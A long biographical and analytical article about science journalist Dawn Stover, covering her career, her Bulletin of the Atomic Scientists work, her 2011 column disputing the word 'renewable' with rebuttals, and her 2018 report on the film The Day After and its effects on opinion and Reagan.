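# Dawn Stover: science journalist and contributing editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

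## Her career, from Harper's and Popular Science to the Bulletin

Dawn Stover is an American science journalist and a contributing editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine and website that covers man-made threats to humanity. A contributing editor is a regular writer who is listed on a publication's masthead but is usually not a full-time employee. Stover previously spent two decades as an editor at Popular Science, and she has freelanced widely, often on the environment. Her subjects at the Bulletin have included renewable energy, nuclear war, hunger and the effects of chatbots on mental health.

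According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she started out at Harper's magazine and then worked for 20 years as an editor at Popular Science, at the time the world's largest-circulation consumer science magazine. By early 2009 she was an editor at large there, a title magazines tend to give to experienced people who no longer run a desk. In November 2013 the Popular Science masthead listed her as a contributing editor. The 20 years may or may not include these later roles. Her work for the two magazines overlapped, since she was already writing columns for the Bulletin in 2011.

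Her freelance work has appeared in The New York Times and in national magazines such as New Scientist, Scientific American, Outside and MIT Technology Review. She works in the Pacific Northwest, according to Common Dreams' *Dawn Stover* page, and many of the outlets she has written for are regional, including High Country News, Columbia Insight, The Oregonian and Underscore. She has also written for the Native American news outlets Indian Country Today and Indianz.com. For five years she taught part-time as an adjunct instructor in New York University's Science, Health and Environmental Reporting Program.

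### "Not So Silent Spring" and the 2010 honors

One of her freelance articles, "Not So Silent Spring," ran in Conservation Magazine in early 2009. Its title plays on *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. Stover wrote about how wild animals change their calls to be heard over noise. *The Lullaby of Taxis*, in The Wilson Quarterly, retells her examples, including European blackbirds that imitated ambulance sirens, car alarms and ringtones. Researchers doubted the first reports and asked for tapes, which contained near-perfect copies of the sounds. On one tape, made near a golf course, the birds imitated a golf cart backing up.

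The explanation she reported starts from the acoustic spectrum, the range of pitches that animals have to share. Many biologists now think that calls are not spread across this range more or less at random, as was once assumed, and that when cars, ships or jets fill part of it, the animals that used that part begin to adapt. Great tits in the Netherlands have moved to higher pitches, above the low rumble of traffic. European robins now sing mainly at night. Nightingales in Berlin sing louder on weekday mornings than at weekends, when there are fewer cars. The blackbirds' mimicry has a different cause. Females prefer mature males, a large repertoire marks a male as mature, and imitating a siren adds to the repertoire.

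Stover then extended her argument to the sea, where some scholars think noise is growing even faster than in cities. About twice as many ships were in service as in the 1960s, and they were bigger and louder. Researchers think humpback whales dive to a deep layer of water where sound travels for hundreds of miles, and sing there to reach one another. That layer also carries noise from offshore drilling and commercial shipping. Canadian scientists had found that beluga whales change the frequency of their calls when icebreakers are near.

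The evidence for these cases is uneven. The Berlin nightingales come close to a natural experiment, because traffic rises and falls over the week while the place and the species stay the same. Researchers observed the robins singing at night but inferred the reason. The most alarming part of the article was a projection that, if the trends continued, new subspecies might arise that could not understand one another, and birds that cannot sing higher, such as orioles and house sparrows, might lose the ability to communicate. Stover closed by suggesting that humans, who already dominate the material world, may be "extending their fierce control to the audible one."

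*The Best American Science and Nature Writing 2010* (Folger, 2010), edited by the physicist Freeman Dyson, reprinted the article. The article takes up about six pages in the section "The Environment: Gloom and Doom," directly before two New Yorker articles by Elizabeth Kolbert. Kolbert later joined the panel of experts that advises the Bulletin and sets its Doomsday Clock.

Another of Stover's articles received a special citation from the Knight-Risser Prize for Western Environmental Journalism, also in 2010. Alumni of a journalism fellowship at Stanford University launched the prize in 2005 to honor the reporter James V. Risser, according to the JSK Fellowships' *History* page. For more than a decade, it went to published work on environmental issues in the North American West. Lewis Kamb won the 2010 prize. The other special citation went to Jonathan Thompson, then editor in chief of High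 Country News, for a story about Wyoming's wind energy boom and a wealthy oilman who fought wind farms in the mountains where he owned ranches. In *A special honor*, Thompson (2010) said he was flattered to share the podium with Kamb and Stover.

### The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

The Bulletin is very different from Popular Science. Scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American program to build the first atomic bombs, started it in Chicago in 1945. The Bulletin's own short history lists Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer among the founders, but Kim (2020), in *Panic Time*, a profile of the magazine for the Columbia Journalism Review, writes that Einstein became involved later, as the founder of its board of sponsors. The first issue, a slight, mimeographed newsletter, called for the elimination of nuclear weapons and for international control of atomic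 energy. The founders also set out to "educate the public" about the problems that nuclear energy would bring.

The Bulletin began covering climate change early. In the November 1961 issue, the German climatologist H.E. Landsberg wrote about deliberately altering the weather of the whole planet and warned that a mistake could be disastrous. In the magazine's first cover story on climate change, in February 1978, the meteorologist William W. Kellogg answered the question of whether mankind was warming the Earth with "an unqualified 'yes.'" Two historians whom Kim quotes say that around 1989 the magazine was still printing climate science next to heated denials that warming posed any threat. Its experts still disagree about nuclear power, which some of the early scientists had hoped would replace fossil fuels. Robert Socolow, a Princeton professor on the Science and Security Board, said at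 the Bulletin's 2019 annual meeting that he was "still going back and forth."

John Mecklin became editor in chief in 2011, the year of Stover's column on renewable energy. He told Kim that climate then made up about a quarter or 30 percent of the magazine. By 2020, he estimated, the mix was roughly 40 percent nuclear and 40 percent climate. Most of the rest covered "disruptive technologies," the Bulletin's heading for new technologies with large risks, including artificial intelligence (AI) and cyberweapons. Mecklin described these technologies as a threat multiplier for the other two subjects. In *Introduction*, which opened a magazine issue on disruptive technologies, Goudarzi (2025) named misinformation and AI as the two forces that matter most at present. Biological threats have since become a separate heading on the website, and in June Salon (2026) listed four subjects in the Bulletin's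 remit, one more than Mecklin had.

When Kim visited, Mecklin supervised six editors, and seven other people handled administration, publicity and fundraising. The Bulletin stopped printing in 2008 and now publishes free articles on its website and a magazine for subscribers six times a year. Most of the pieces are written by unpaid experts with day jobs, so a career journalist like Stover is in the minority among contributors. That may make her more useful, because the Bulletin has been trying to widen its readership. Mecklin told Kim that he wanted readers in the White House and the Kremlin, and also "at the kitchen table." By early 2020 the editors had begun to run more interviews, explainers and personal essays, and the website had 236,000 visits a month, up from about 42,000 in 2013.

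The Bulletin also does some advocacy. In 2019 its president, Rachel Bronson, went with two of its board leaders, former California governor Jerry Brown and former defense secretary William Perry, to see Nancy Pelosi and Charles Schumer, the Democratic leaders in Congress. They argued for arms control, diplomacy and science-based policy on climate and nuclear weapons. Those are the positions of the organization and its boards, and the magazine's writers do not necessarily share them.

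### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin is best known for the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The clock began as a cover design in 1947, drawn by Martyl Langsdorf, a landscape painter whose husband had worked on the Manhattan Project. She set it at seven minutes to midnight. Coeditor Eugene Rabinowitch first moved the hands in 1949, bringing them four minutes closer to midnight after the Soviet Union tested a nuclear device.

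The Science and Security Board, a panel of experts, now sets the Doomsday Clock each year in consultation with the Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. Journalists at the Bulletin no longer make that decision, and Stover has no part in it. Mecklin edits the statement that explains the result. The Clock reached two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs, and it returned there in 2018. In 2020 the board switched from minutes to seconds and set the Clock at 100. It was still at 89 seconds at the start of 2026 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), and on January 27 the board moved it to 85, the closest to midnight it has ever been.

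Most of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains the board's reasons. The board cited the 2025 wars and strikes involving nuclear powers, in Ukraine, South Asia and Iran, and the coming expiry of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. On climate, it cited record carbon dioxide levels and the Trump administration's campaign against renewable energy. Its biological worries included "mirror life," synthetic cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might escape the normal controls on growth and spread through every ecosystem. The board was also concerned about the adoption of AI by the armed forces of the United States, Russia and China, its possible use in designing new pathogens, and its effect on public debate. It noted that language models "hallucinate," or present false statements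 as fact.

The board explains the Clock's setting in prose and attaches no probability to it, so the Clock is less exact than Salon suggests in calling it an attempt to gauge the likelihood of a catastrophe. The move from 89 seconds to 85 shows that the experts think matters have become worse, but gives very little indication of how much worse. Skeptics, most of them on the political right, have mocked doomsday predictions in general. At the Bulletin's 2019 meeting, Elizabeth Talerman, a communications consultant, raised a milder objection, advising against phrases like "existential threat" because they dishearten people. Mark Strauss, a former editor, partly defended the magazine itself, telling Kim that it has done as much to debunk overblown threats, such as a fear that terrorists would start huge forest fires, as to publicize real ones.

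### Her subjects at the Bulletin

Stover was writing columns for the Bulletin by 2011 and was a contributing editor by March 2020, when Kim's profile appeared. The Bulletin's *Dawn Stover* page still listed her as a contributing editor in June 2026. Her pieces cover all three of the magazine's main subjects.

| Date | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The word "renewable" as a label for energy | Column |
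| 2018 | *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war | Report |
| By March 2020 | "SUV shaming" | Article |
| 2020 | Nuclear war planning, with the journalist Fred Kaplan | Interview |
| 2023 | Chatbots and mental health | Article |
| May 2024 | Hunger in a changing climate, with Catherine Bertini | Interview |
| Autumn 2024 | The security of US elections, with Lawrence Norden | Interview |

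Kim's profile briefly mentions Stover's story about SUVs. Kim listened in on an editorial meeting where the staff reviewed their social media figures, and the story was "doing well on the interwebs." Stover's chatbot article came out in a year when AI had become a large subject for the whole magazine. That September, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) was promoting an entire issue on AI's hype, perils and promise.

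The Bulletin's May 2024 issue was about the future of food under climate change. Stover's contribution was apparently "Catherine Bertini on eliminating hunger in a changing climate," which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) sent to newsletter readers on May 23. Bertini is a former head of the United Nations World Food Programme. The interview with Norden, an elections specialist, dates from the run-up to the November 2024 US election and appears in the Bulletin's *artificial intelligence* listing.

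The Bulletin files some of Stover's work, including a climate piece, under "Columnists" and "Opinion," and other work, including a piece on nuclear weapons, under "Interviews." The distinction matters to readers who want to know what Stover thinks, because she makes her own argument in a column, while in an interview she chooses the person and the questions but the answers are someone else's.

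## A 2011 column against the word "renewable"

In November 2011 the Bulletin published "The Myth of Renewable Energy," a column in which Stover objected to the word "renewable," which hardly anyone was disputing. She agreed that sunlight and wind are practically inexhaustible, but pointed out that the equipment that captures them requires metals, concrete, land and often water, which are finite. The American wind industry's trade association replied that she was confused, and bloggers with quite different politics took up the column almost immediately.

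### The argument

*The Myth Of Renewable Energy* (Stover, 2012), a partial reprint of the column, begins with the words "clean" and "green." Clean energy means solar panels to some people and "clean coal" or nuclear power to others, and a politician's green jobs could be at General Motors or Greenpeace. Writers often put both words in quotation marks for that reason. Stover wrote that they don't do the same with "renewable" because people of all political views have tacitly agreed that it covers solar, wind, water, biomass (fuel from plants and organic waste) and geothermal power (heat from underground). She used the US Energy Department's definition for children, in which renewable energy comes from "things that won't run out" and non-renewable energy comes from oil, coal, natural gas and uranium.

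She objected that running lights and trains on wind and sunlight also takes "raw materials, real estate, and other things that will run out one day," and that people have to mine, drill and bulldoze to get them.

She then went through the sources. Sunlight will last at least another four billion years, but the photovoltaic panels that turn it directly into electricity will wear out. Solar-thermal plants, which use the sun's heat to make steam for a turbine, can also draw on desert groundwater. *The myth of "renewable" energy* (2011), a post on the conservative American site Hot Air, has the longest quotations from this part of the column, including her example of the Blythe Solar Power Project in California, which was due to open in 2013 as the largest in the world. Its designers had switched to air cooling to cut its water use by 90 percent, but it would still need about 600 acre-feet of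 groundwater a year (some 195 million gallons) for jobs such as washing the mirrors.

Wind turbines need steel, concrete and rare-earth metals such as neodymium and dysprosium. Dams need far more steel and concrete. Vice's *Is renewable energy a myth*, published on the same day as the column, summarized more of her examples: hydropower destroys ecosystems, geothermal plants can use groundwater faster than rain replaces it, and transmission lines also need land and materials. Biomass competes with other needs, such as food.

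To show the scale of the problem, Stover listed what it would take to meet all the world's energy demand in 2030 from these sources. The list included 3.8 million wind turbines, 1.7 billion rooftop solar systems, 89,000 large solar plants, about 1.2 million wave and tidal machines, 5,350 geothermal plants and 900 hydroelectric plants. "That's a heckuva lot of neodymium," she added. Design Observer (2011) had cited nearly the same totals that February, from an estimate in the journal Energy Policy that assumed 5-megawatt turbines. Stover wrongly described the turbines as having twice the capacity of the largest then in existence, when a few offshore turbines of the same size were already running.

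Stover criticized the word more harshly than the technology. "Renewable energy," she wrote, is "a meaningless term with no established standards." Nekota quoted the rest of the passage in *Is green energy a myth*, a thread on a forum for owners of the Nissan Leaf electric car. In it, she said that no current energy technology is truly renewable as now deployed and that the hope of finding a completely clean and recyclable one is "a mirage." But she also wrote that renewable technologies often damage the climate less than conventional ones and create fewer toxic wastes, and she did not tell anyone to stop building them. Big Think's *Renewable Energy Is a Myth* quotes her closing sentence, which proposed using less energy and sharing finite resources more fairly "among nations and generations." Until then, she suggested, people might as well call this energy "miscellaneous."

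### The wind industry's reply

*Fact check*, the response from the trade association American Clean Power, mainly argued that "renewable energy" means "renewable energy sources." Wind turbines never need fuel delivered, and American wind farms were generating enough electricity each year for about 11 million average homes without depleting the wind.

Applying Stover's test to fossil fuels strengthens the reply. Coal is non-renewable because burning it leaves less coal, not because the power station contains steel. If the materials in the machine decided whether a source was renewable, nearly every energy source would fall into the same class, and the word would no longer distinguish fuels that people use up from wind, which they don't. Stover more or less accepted this, since she suggested "miscellaneous" herself. But readers who want to know which sources will still be there in a thousand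 years would lose a useful word for no benefit.

She was also wrong about standards, at least for Europe. New World Encyclopedia's *Renewable energy* gives definitions from the European Union and from Germany's Renewable Energy Act, both of which are lists of the sources that count. Some entries are odd, such as landfill gas and, in Germany, the biodegradable part of municipal waste, so Stover could fairly have called the lists partly arbitrary. Physics Today's *Basic choices and constraints on long term energy supplies* had earlier called the term misleading for a different reason, that nobody can regenerate energy after using it. That is sound physics, but it does not contradict the industry's definition, because the sun supplies new energy every day.

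### One turbine, in tons and megawatt-hours

The dispute depends on the difference between a flow and a stock. A flow is a rate, such as the energy that wind carries past a hillside each second, and using it today doesn't reduce what is available tomorrow. A stock is a fixed amount, such as the neodymium in an ore deposit, which mining depletes.

The foundation of a 2-megawatt turbine on land can take up to 1,000 tons of concrete and 165 tons of steel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Are Wind Turbines Made?*. Based on figures in OpenEI's *Wind Overview*, an energy database, the nacelle (the housing at the top of the tower) weighs 36 to 72 tons, and each of the three blades weighs 13 to 18 tons. Scientific American's *Rare Earths* puts such a turbine at hundreds of tons, with about 300 kilograms of neodymium in its magnets. A total of 1,500 tons for the turbine and its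 foundation is probably a generous estimate.

How much electricity a turbine produces depends on its capacity factor, which is its actual output as a share of its maximum. Onshore wind averaged 36 percent in 2023, according to Zero Carbon Analytics' *Debunking common renewable energy myths*. At that rate, a two-megawatt turbine produces about 6,300 megawatt-hours a year. Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, says turbines last 20 to 30 years. Over 20 years, the turbine would produce about 126,000 megawatt-hours, which works out to 12 kilograms of material per megawatt-hour, including 2.4 grams of neodymium.

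A coal plant burns roughly half a ton of coal per megawatt-hour, so matching the turbine's output would take about 63,000 tons, some 40 times the weight of the turbine and its foundation. Unlike the burned coal, the turbine's steel and neodymium could still be recycled.

This arithmetic leaves out the waste rock from mining, which is considerable for both coal and rare earths, and it counts a ton of concrete the same as a ton of toxic sludge. It also covers only one generation of machines. Turbines need replacing after 20 or 30 years, so the fleet needs either new mining or very good recycling for as long as people want the electricity. This is the part of Stover's argument that holds under any definition of "renewable." The wind association replied briefly that the world is unlikely to run out of steel and cement in the foreseeable future.

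### Steam, wood and neodymium

Her argument is stronger for geothermal power and biomass than for wind, because their sources can run down. The wind association mentioned both examples only as signs that she had taken "a confusing path." But The Geysers, in Northern California, is a clear case of a geothermal source running down. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *The Geysers Region Losing Its Steam* reported that pressure at the world's largest complex of geothermal plants had dropped to less than half its level three decades before. The heat was still there, but the plants had been using up the water that carried it. Scientific American's *California Heats Up over Natural Steam* describes how operators later began to pump water 5,000 to 10,000 feet down, where hot rock turns it into steam.

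Wood, too, is renewable only if it grows back as fast as people burn it, as Skeptoid (2011) pointed out five months before Stover's column. It gave Haiti, which then got 60 percent of its energy from charcoal, as a test case. Biomass, mostly wood and dung, made up about three quarters of the world's renewable energy at the time, while wind, sun, tides, waves and geothermal heat together supplied half a percent of all energy. Most of what people counted as renewable in 2011 was therefore renewable only under certain conditions.

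The evidence on neodymium partly supports both sides. If Stover's 3.8 million turbines used it at the same rate as the 2-megawatt turbine above, they would contain almost 3 million tons. Coal miners dig up more than 8 billion tons of coal every year. Even if producing each ton of neodymium required moving a thousand tons of rock, mining enough for all the turbines would move less material than one year of coal mining.

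Many turbines also do without it. The American Wind Energy Association's *Rare earths and wind turbines* (2018) reported that about 2 percent of American turbines contained rare earths, and quoted the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who says that magnet-free machines can do the same work. The association had an interest in reporting a low number, and its figure covers only the United States. In Britain, developers are installing turbines that contain large quantities of neodymium magnets, according to the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Windfall* (2026).

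Rare earth supply still limits how fast the world can build turbines, and the problem is more serious than the association allowed when it replied to Stover that higher prices and new producers were already solving it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Just and Sustainable Solutions for the Mining and Recycling of Rare Earth* cites a 2020 projection by the European Commission's research center that demand for neodymium and dysprosium in 2030 could be more than two and a half times the expected supply. The projection assumed a fully renewable energy system by 2050 and only small improvements in technology. Mining these metals also releases fluoride and arsenic, which can deform bones. Recycling will help, but slowly. The National Engineering Policy Centre estimates that by 2038 Britain will be taking down enough turbines to recover about a thousand tons of neodymium a year, compared with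 the 3 million tons in Stover's scenario.

### Hot Air, Slashdot and other readers

Hot Air used the column to support a conclusion Stover had not drawn. Its last quotation begins at the word "But," just after her concession that renewables are often less damaging. The post then adds that the United States would be "even more reliant on foreign and rare resources" than it was with fossil fuels, and that "energy independence" therefore needs quotation marks too. Stover had written about sharing resources among nations, which is nearly the opposite concern. The post also overlooks the difference between fuel and equipment. Losing oil imports causes a country trouble within weeks, whereas losing neodymium imports stops it from building certain new turbines but leaves it with the ones it has.

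Hot Air also argued that solar panels are not very "green," quoting a New York Times report that a panel needs about a year to generate the electricity used to make its polysilicon, the purified silicon in its cells. Panels last 20 to 30 years, so a year's output is a small part of what they generate.

In a post on the technology forum Slashdot titled *The Myth of Renewable Energy*, Harperdog recommended the column to "anyone who thinks they know how to combat climate change." The post drew 835 comments. Many readers objected that coal and nuclear plants also need steel, concrete and mines. One asked whether people should give up on something because it was much better but not perfect. Another thought that conventional plants take far more material than renewable ones, which is true only if one counts the fuel. A third explained that the neodymium problem is particular to wind because large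 power stations reach 98 or 99 percent efficiency with copper and steel, while an electromagnet in a generator the size of a wind turbine's can use close to 5 percent of the output.

In the most useful comment, a commenter calculated that a one-gigawatt coal plant uses about 13,500 acre-feet of water a year, compared with 600 for the Blythe project. The coal plant runs for many more hours, but that explains only part of the gap of more than twenty to one. Developers were also finding a way to use less water. Circle of Blue's *Economics and Water Concerns Alter the Solar Landscape in the US West* reports that one Arizona project cut its planned water use by almost 99 percent when it changed from solar-thermal collectors to photovoltaic panels. Stover's figure was a fair criticism of one design that the industry was already moving away from.

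Nekota, on the Leaf forum, counted the Bulletin among political groups that "do not present a balanced view." The column's main weakness is that Stover gave large totals for renewable energy but none for the coal, oil and gas it would replace. More recently Meigs, in *The 'Renewable' Boondoggle*, an opinion column from The Wall Street Journal, also called for dropping the "obsolete term," though not for Stover's reason. He wants engineering and economics to guide the grid and has hopes for nuclear power.

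### Using less energy

Some readers did address her actual conclusion. One Slashdot commenter wrote that the only real solution is to use less and less energy, and Vice, which printed her concession in full, reached much the same conclusion. In American Scientist, Smil (2011) noted that the United States and Canada use twice as much energy per person as other wealthy countries with similar levels of human development, and criticized both for looking for technical fixes instead of learning to live on less.

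Lower demand would ease the shortage of materials, but the case for it does not depend on what people call wind power. Do the Math's *Inexhaustible Flows?*, a physicist's version of Stover's point, treats the materials problem as less important than what people do with abundant energy, such as clearing forests and draining swamps. The Center for Ecozoic Studies quotes the 2022 report of the UN's climate panel, which found that demand-side measures could cut emissions by 40 to 70 percent by 2050. These measures include shorter flights and plant-based diets as well as efficient buildings, so they are broader than a cut in energy use. *Technosphere Energy Flow*, however, cites an International Energy Agency projection that world energy use will rise by 33 to 75 percent by 2050.

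Stover returned to the subject in January 2013 with a column on a World Wildlife Fund report about powering whole countries with renewable energy. In another Slashdot post, *Will Renewable Energy Ever Meet All Our Energy Needs?*, Lasrick quotes her remark that renewable energy experts "tend to rhapsodize about the possibilities." She also doubted plans to run a country entirely on wind or nuclear power. This was a claim about feasibility, so unlike a definition, it can be checked against events. Renewables passed coal as the world's main source of electricity in 2025, according to National Geographic's *Busting the 5 biggest myths about renewable energy*. That is faster progress than her tone suggested, although electricity is only part of energy use and no country runs on solar power alone.

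Stover criticized renewable energy but did not doubt climate change. In an early 2020 article that Grist republished, she compared the warming planet to COVID-19 patients in a Washington nursing home who had gone from no symptoms to death within hours. Her skepticism about renewable energy was also not the magazine's position. In a note introducing the November issue (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021), the editor singled out systems that use spare solar and wind power to make hydrogen and store it underground for months or years, and called them "as hopeful as anything I've read in the climate space for quite some time."

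## Reporting on nuclear war: "The Day After" and the Kaplan interview

Stover wrote her 2011 column mostly from published figures. For her 2018 report on nuclear war, she went to Lawrence, Kansas, and interviewed people who had taken part in a television film there 35 years earlier. The Bulletin published the report, "Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after The Day After," that December, together with an interview with the newscaster Ted Koppel. The political magazine The Nation also ran Stover's text, under the title *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality*. In the Bulletin's announcement, *Immerse yourself in a movie that changed the world*, Spinazze (2018) names Stover as the author and quotes two of her sentences, which appear word for word in The Nation.

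### The film and the people of Lawrence

*The Day After* shows how people in and around Kansas City experience a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. A conflict in Europe escalates, American missiles rise from silos near farmhouses, and people in Lawrence, 40 miles west of Kansas City, realize that Soviet missiles will follow. Nearly all the main characters are dead or dying by the end. ABC showed the film on November 20, 1983, without commercial breaks in the last hour. More than 100 million people watched, nearly two-thirds of the viewing audience. In *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, a history of the film's reception, Overpeck (2012) writes that the filmmakers turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war.

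Locals played about 65 of the 80 speaking parts. Stover met Jack Wright, a retired theater professor who cast the extras. His stepdaughter, Ellen Anthony, played a farm girl who asks her father whether there will be a war. For one scene, the crew filled the university's basketball arena with cots for victims of radiation sickness. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told the extras that nobody would leave the room alive in a real war. David Longhurst, who was mayor at the time and had a son the same age as the farm girl, told Stover that the film "was personal" for people in Lawrence.

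Much of the report covers how people used the film. Louise and Allan Hanson, leaders of the local peace coalition, helped build a campaign around it called "Let Lawrence Live." Louise once wrote to Senator Bob Dole on 1,000 consecutive days, each time with a new reason to halt the arms race. Josh Baran, a young media strategist with a budget of about $50,000, helped with the campaign. Meyer let him take home a copy of the unfinished film and told him to "do what you want with it, and don't tell me." Baran traveled the country publicizing the ABC film without the network's knowledge. He told ABC about halfway through, when it could do little to stop him.

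Bob Swan, an insurance salesman, worked to bring Americans and Russians together. At a 1983 reception for Soviet athletes, Longhurst and a Soviet shot putter, who shared no language, got past the awkwardness by showing each other photographs of their children. Longhurst told the story in public the next day and said it would be wonderful if the two countries' leaders could meet in a place like Lawrence. The leaders never did, but after more than seven years of work by Swan and others, about 300 Soviet citizens came to Kansas in October 1990 for a "Meeting for Peace."

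### Parallels between 1983 and 2018

Stover revisited the film because she thought the world again faced the kind of danger it had faced when ABC aired it. She drew several comparisons.

| | 1983 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Europe | NATO began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany | President Trump announced plans to leave the 1987 treaty that had resolved the dispute |
| False alarms | A Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, rightly disbelieved a warning of incoming American missiles | People in Hawaii received a false missile alert and waited 38 minutes for the correction |
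| Military exercises | Some Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a first strike | Russia jammed GPS signals during a NATO exercise in Norway |
| Presidential language | Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" | Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" |

Some of these comparisons are closer than others. Petrov's decision could have affected whether the Soviet Union launched its own missiles, whereas the Hawaii alert frightened the public without bringing American forces closer to a launch. Jamming GPS signals is also much less serious than putting Soviet bases on high alert, as happened during Able Archer. The treaty comparison is the best one, and later events supported it, since the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. However, she wrote that the treaty banned ground-launched and air-launched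 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, when it covered only the ground-launched ones.

Stover thought the big difference was that the public no longer cared. She wrote that Americans in 2018 were "largely" forgetting, underestimating or ignoring nuclear weapons, and that the country needed a new national conversation about them. Her own evidence is less clear, because she cited a Gallup poll from that year in which Americans feared North Korea's nuclear program more than any other "critical threat," and another in which about half worried that Trump might launch an attack without justification. Many people were evidently afraid, but they lacked something like the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, which called on both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals and gave frightened people something to join.

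### Did the film change public opinion?

Stover called *The Day After* "arguably the most effective public-service announcement in history." If she meant that it changed public opinion on nuclear weapons, the research does not support her. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports on random nationwide telephone surveys from the evening of the broadcast, some conducted before the film and some after. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not shift. Messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups also showed no new crusade against nuclear weapons. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan.

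A survey taken the same night can only measure immediate reactions. Meyer recalls in *Twelve Words That Changed My Life* that he told reporters few people change their minds overnight. Support also had little room to grow, since some polls in 1982 had already found as many as eight in ten Americans in favor of a freeze, and 74 percent of voters in Lawrence backed one in a referendum that November. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the film did not convert opponents of the freeze, but weaker evidence about whether it made supporters care more.

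Overpeck thinks the film did get people involved. He agrees that it had little effect on opinion about a freeze, citing a George Washington University poll that may well be the same research. But he points to the marches, the new members of freeze groups and the calls to the White House, which switchboard operators took a day to tally. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence. In *40 Years After 'The Day After'*, Kimball (2023) describes watching the film at his parents' home as a student and then helping to form a campus group against nuclear war. He now leads the Arms Control Association in Washington.

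It is hard to tell how much of this activity the film caused. Freeze groups had been planning events around it since late summer, and hundreds of thousands of people had marched in New York in June 1982, long before anyone saw it. Overpeck himself concludes that the film did not inspire public action on its own. The predicted panic did not happen, and the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) credits the film with "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons," but the group had campaigned around the broadcast, and the surveys do not support this claim.

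Stover knew of this research, and well into her report she wrote that the film "did not significantly increase public support for nuclear-arms reductions," though it may have taught viewers more about nuclear war and made them think about it. Her summary is fair, but it doesn't fit well with her line about the most effective public-service announcement in history.

### Did it change Reagan?

The case that the film affected policy depends mostly on Reagan's reaction to it. He watched a tape at Camp David on October 10, 1983, and wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day that the film was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed." Stover called it a turning point for foreign policy. Spinazze went further and said Reagan wrote that the film changed his mind about the direction of nuclear policy.

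Reagan did not write that in his diary. On October 10 he concluded that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war, which was already his policy. In a second *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983), two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to use it to defend what his administration was doing. Stover quoted both entries, so her readers could see that his reaction was mixed. His memoirs give the film more weight and, by Overpeck's account, say it showed him that nobody could win a nuclear war. But Reagan responded by speeding up research on missile defense, and he kept insisting on the Pershing deployment. Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

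Reagan did become more conciliatory over the next few years, but he had reasons other than the film. On the day he called it propaganda, he also had "a most sobering experience," a briefing on the American plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He had asked for that plan in October 1981, so the film did not prompt the briefing. He also wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them. As Stover noted, he made little progress with Moscow until Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

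Stover's evidence included a mistaken report that the Reagan administration sent Meyer a telegram after the 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, telling him that his movie had played a part. Meyer had said in a 2010 interview that the telegram was a myth and that the sentiment came from a friend's letter. He still believes that the film changed Reagan's mind, but he wrongly places the signing of the missile treaty in Iceland. The Reykjavik summit ended without an agreement, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington more than a year later.

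The historian Luc-André Brunet gives a more believable account in The Open University's *'Can anybody hear us?'* (2023). He thinks it would be an exaggeration to say the film changed the course of the Cold War, and calls it one of many factors in Reagan's change of approach.

Stover ended her report by noting that Trump reportedly watched at least four hours of television a day and suggesting that a two-minute clip of Washington in ruins might get his attention, especially on *Fox & Friends*. Perhaps it would, but Reagan resolved to have a deterrent after seeing a whole city destroyed in *The Day After*, and another president might well do the same. Louise Hanson, who had spent decades in the peace movement, was alarmed that a fictional film might have changed a president's views. She told Stover that raising consciousness is "hugely insufficient unless you can translate it into policy."

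### The dilemma in "The Bomb"

Fourteen months later, Stover interviewed Fred Kaplan, a national-security columnist for Slate, about his new book *The Bomb*, which covers how American presidents from Truman to Trump have dealt with nuclear weapons. In *Trump's nuclear insecurities and other secrets from the author of "The Bomb"* (Stover, 2020), she summarized the book's central dilemma for him. The weapons are "meant to be brandished but not used," but nobody can brandish them credibly without making plans to use them.

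Kaplan explained that until the early 1960s, if Soviet or Chinese forces had invaded somewhere vital to the United States, such as West Berlin, the United States planned to fire its entire nuclear arsenal at the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, even if China had no part in the war. The estimated death toll was 285 million. Once the Soviet Union could strike back, carrying out this threat would have been suicidal, and an enemy might reasonably doubt that any president would do it. Strategists therefore began to devise limited nuclear options, which were plans to use a few weapons in the hope that the war would stay small.

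A limited threat is easier to believe. But for it to deter, Kaplan said, the government has to act as if it would use the weapons, and it needs the plans and hardware to do so. Over time, preparing to deter a nuclear war became almost indistinguishable from preparing to fight one. Kaplan calls this the "rabbit hole," and says presidents in a crisis have tried to scramble out of it.

Shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was taped confronting the problem. He first said that 40 missiles, able to destroy 40 Soviet cities, ought to be enough to deter an attack. He then reasoned that if deterrence failed, he would want to destroy the Soviet missiles before they could hit American cities, and might need more than 40 to do it. Kaplan believes Kennedy understood nuclear weapons better than any other president and saw ending the Cold War as the only way out.

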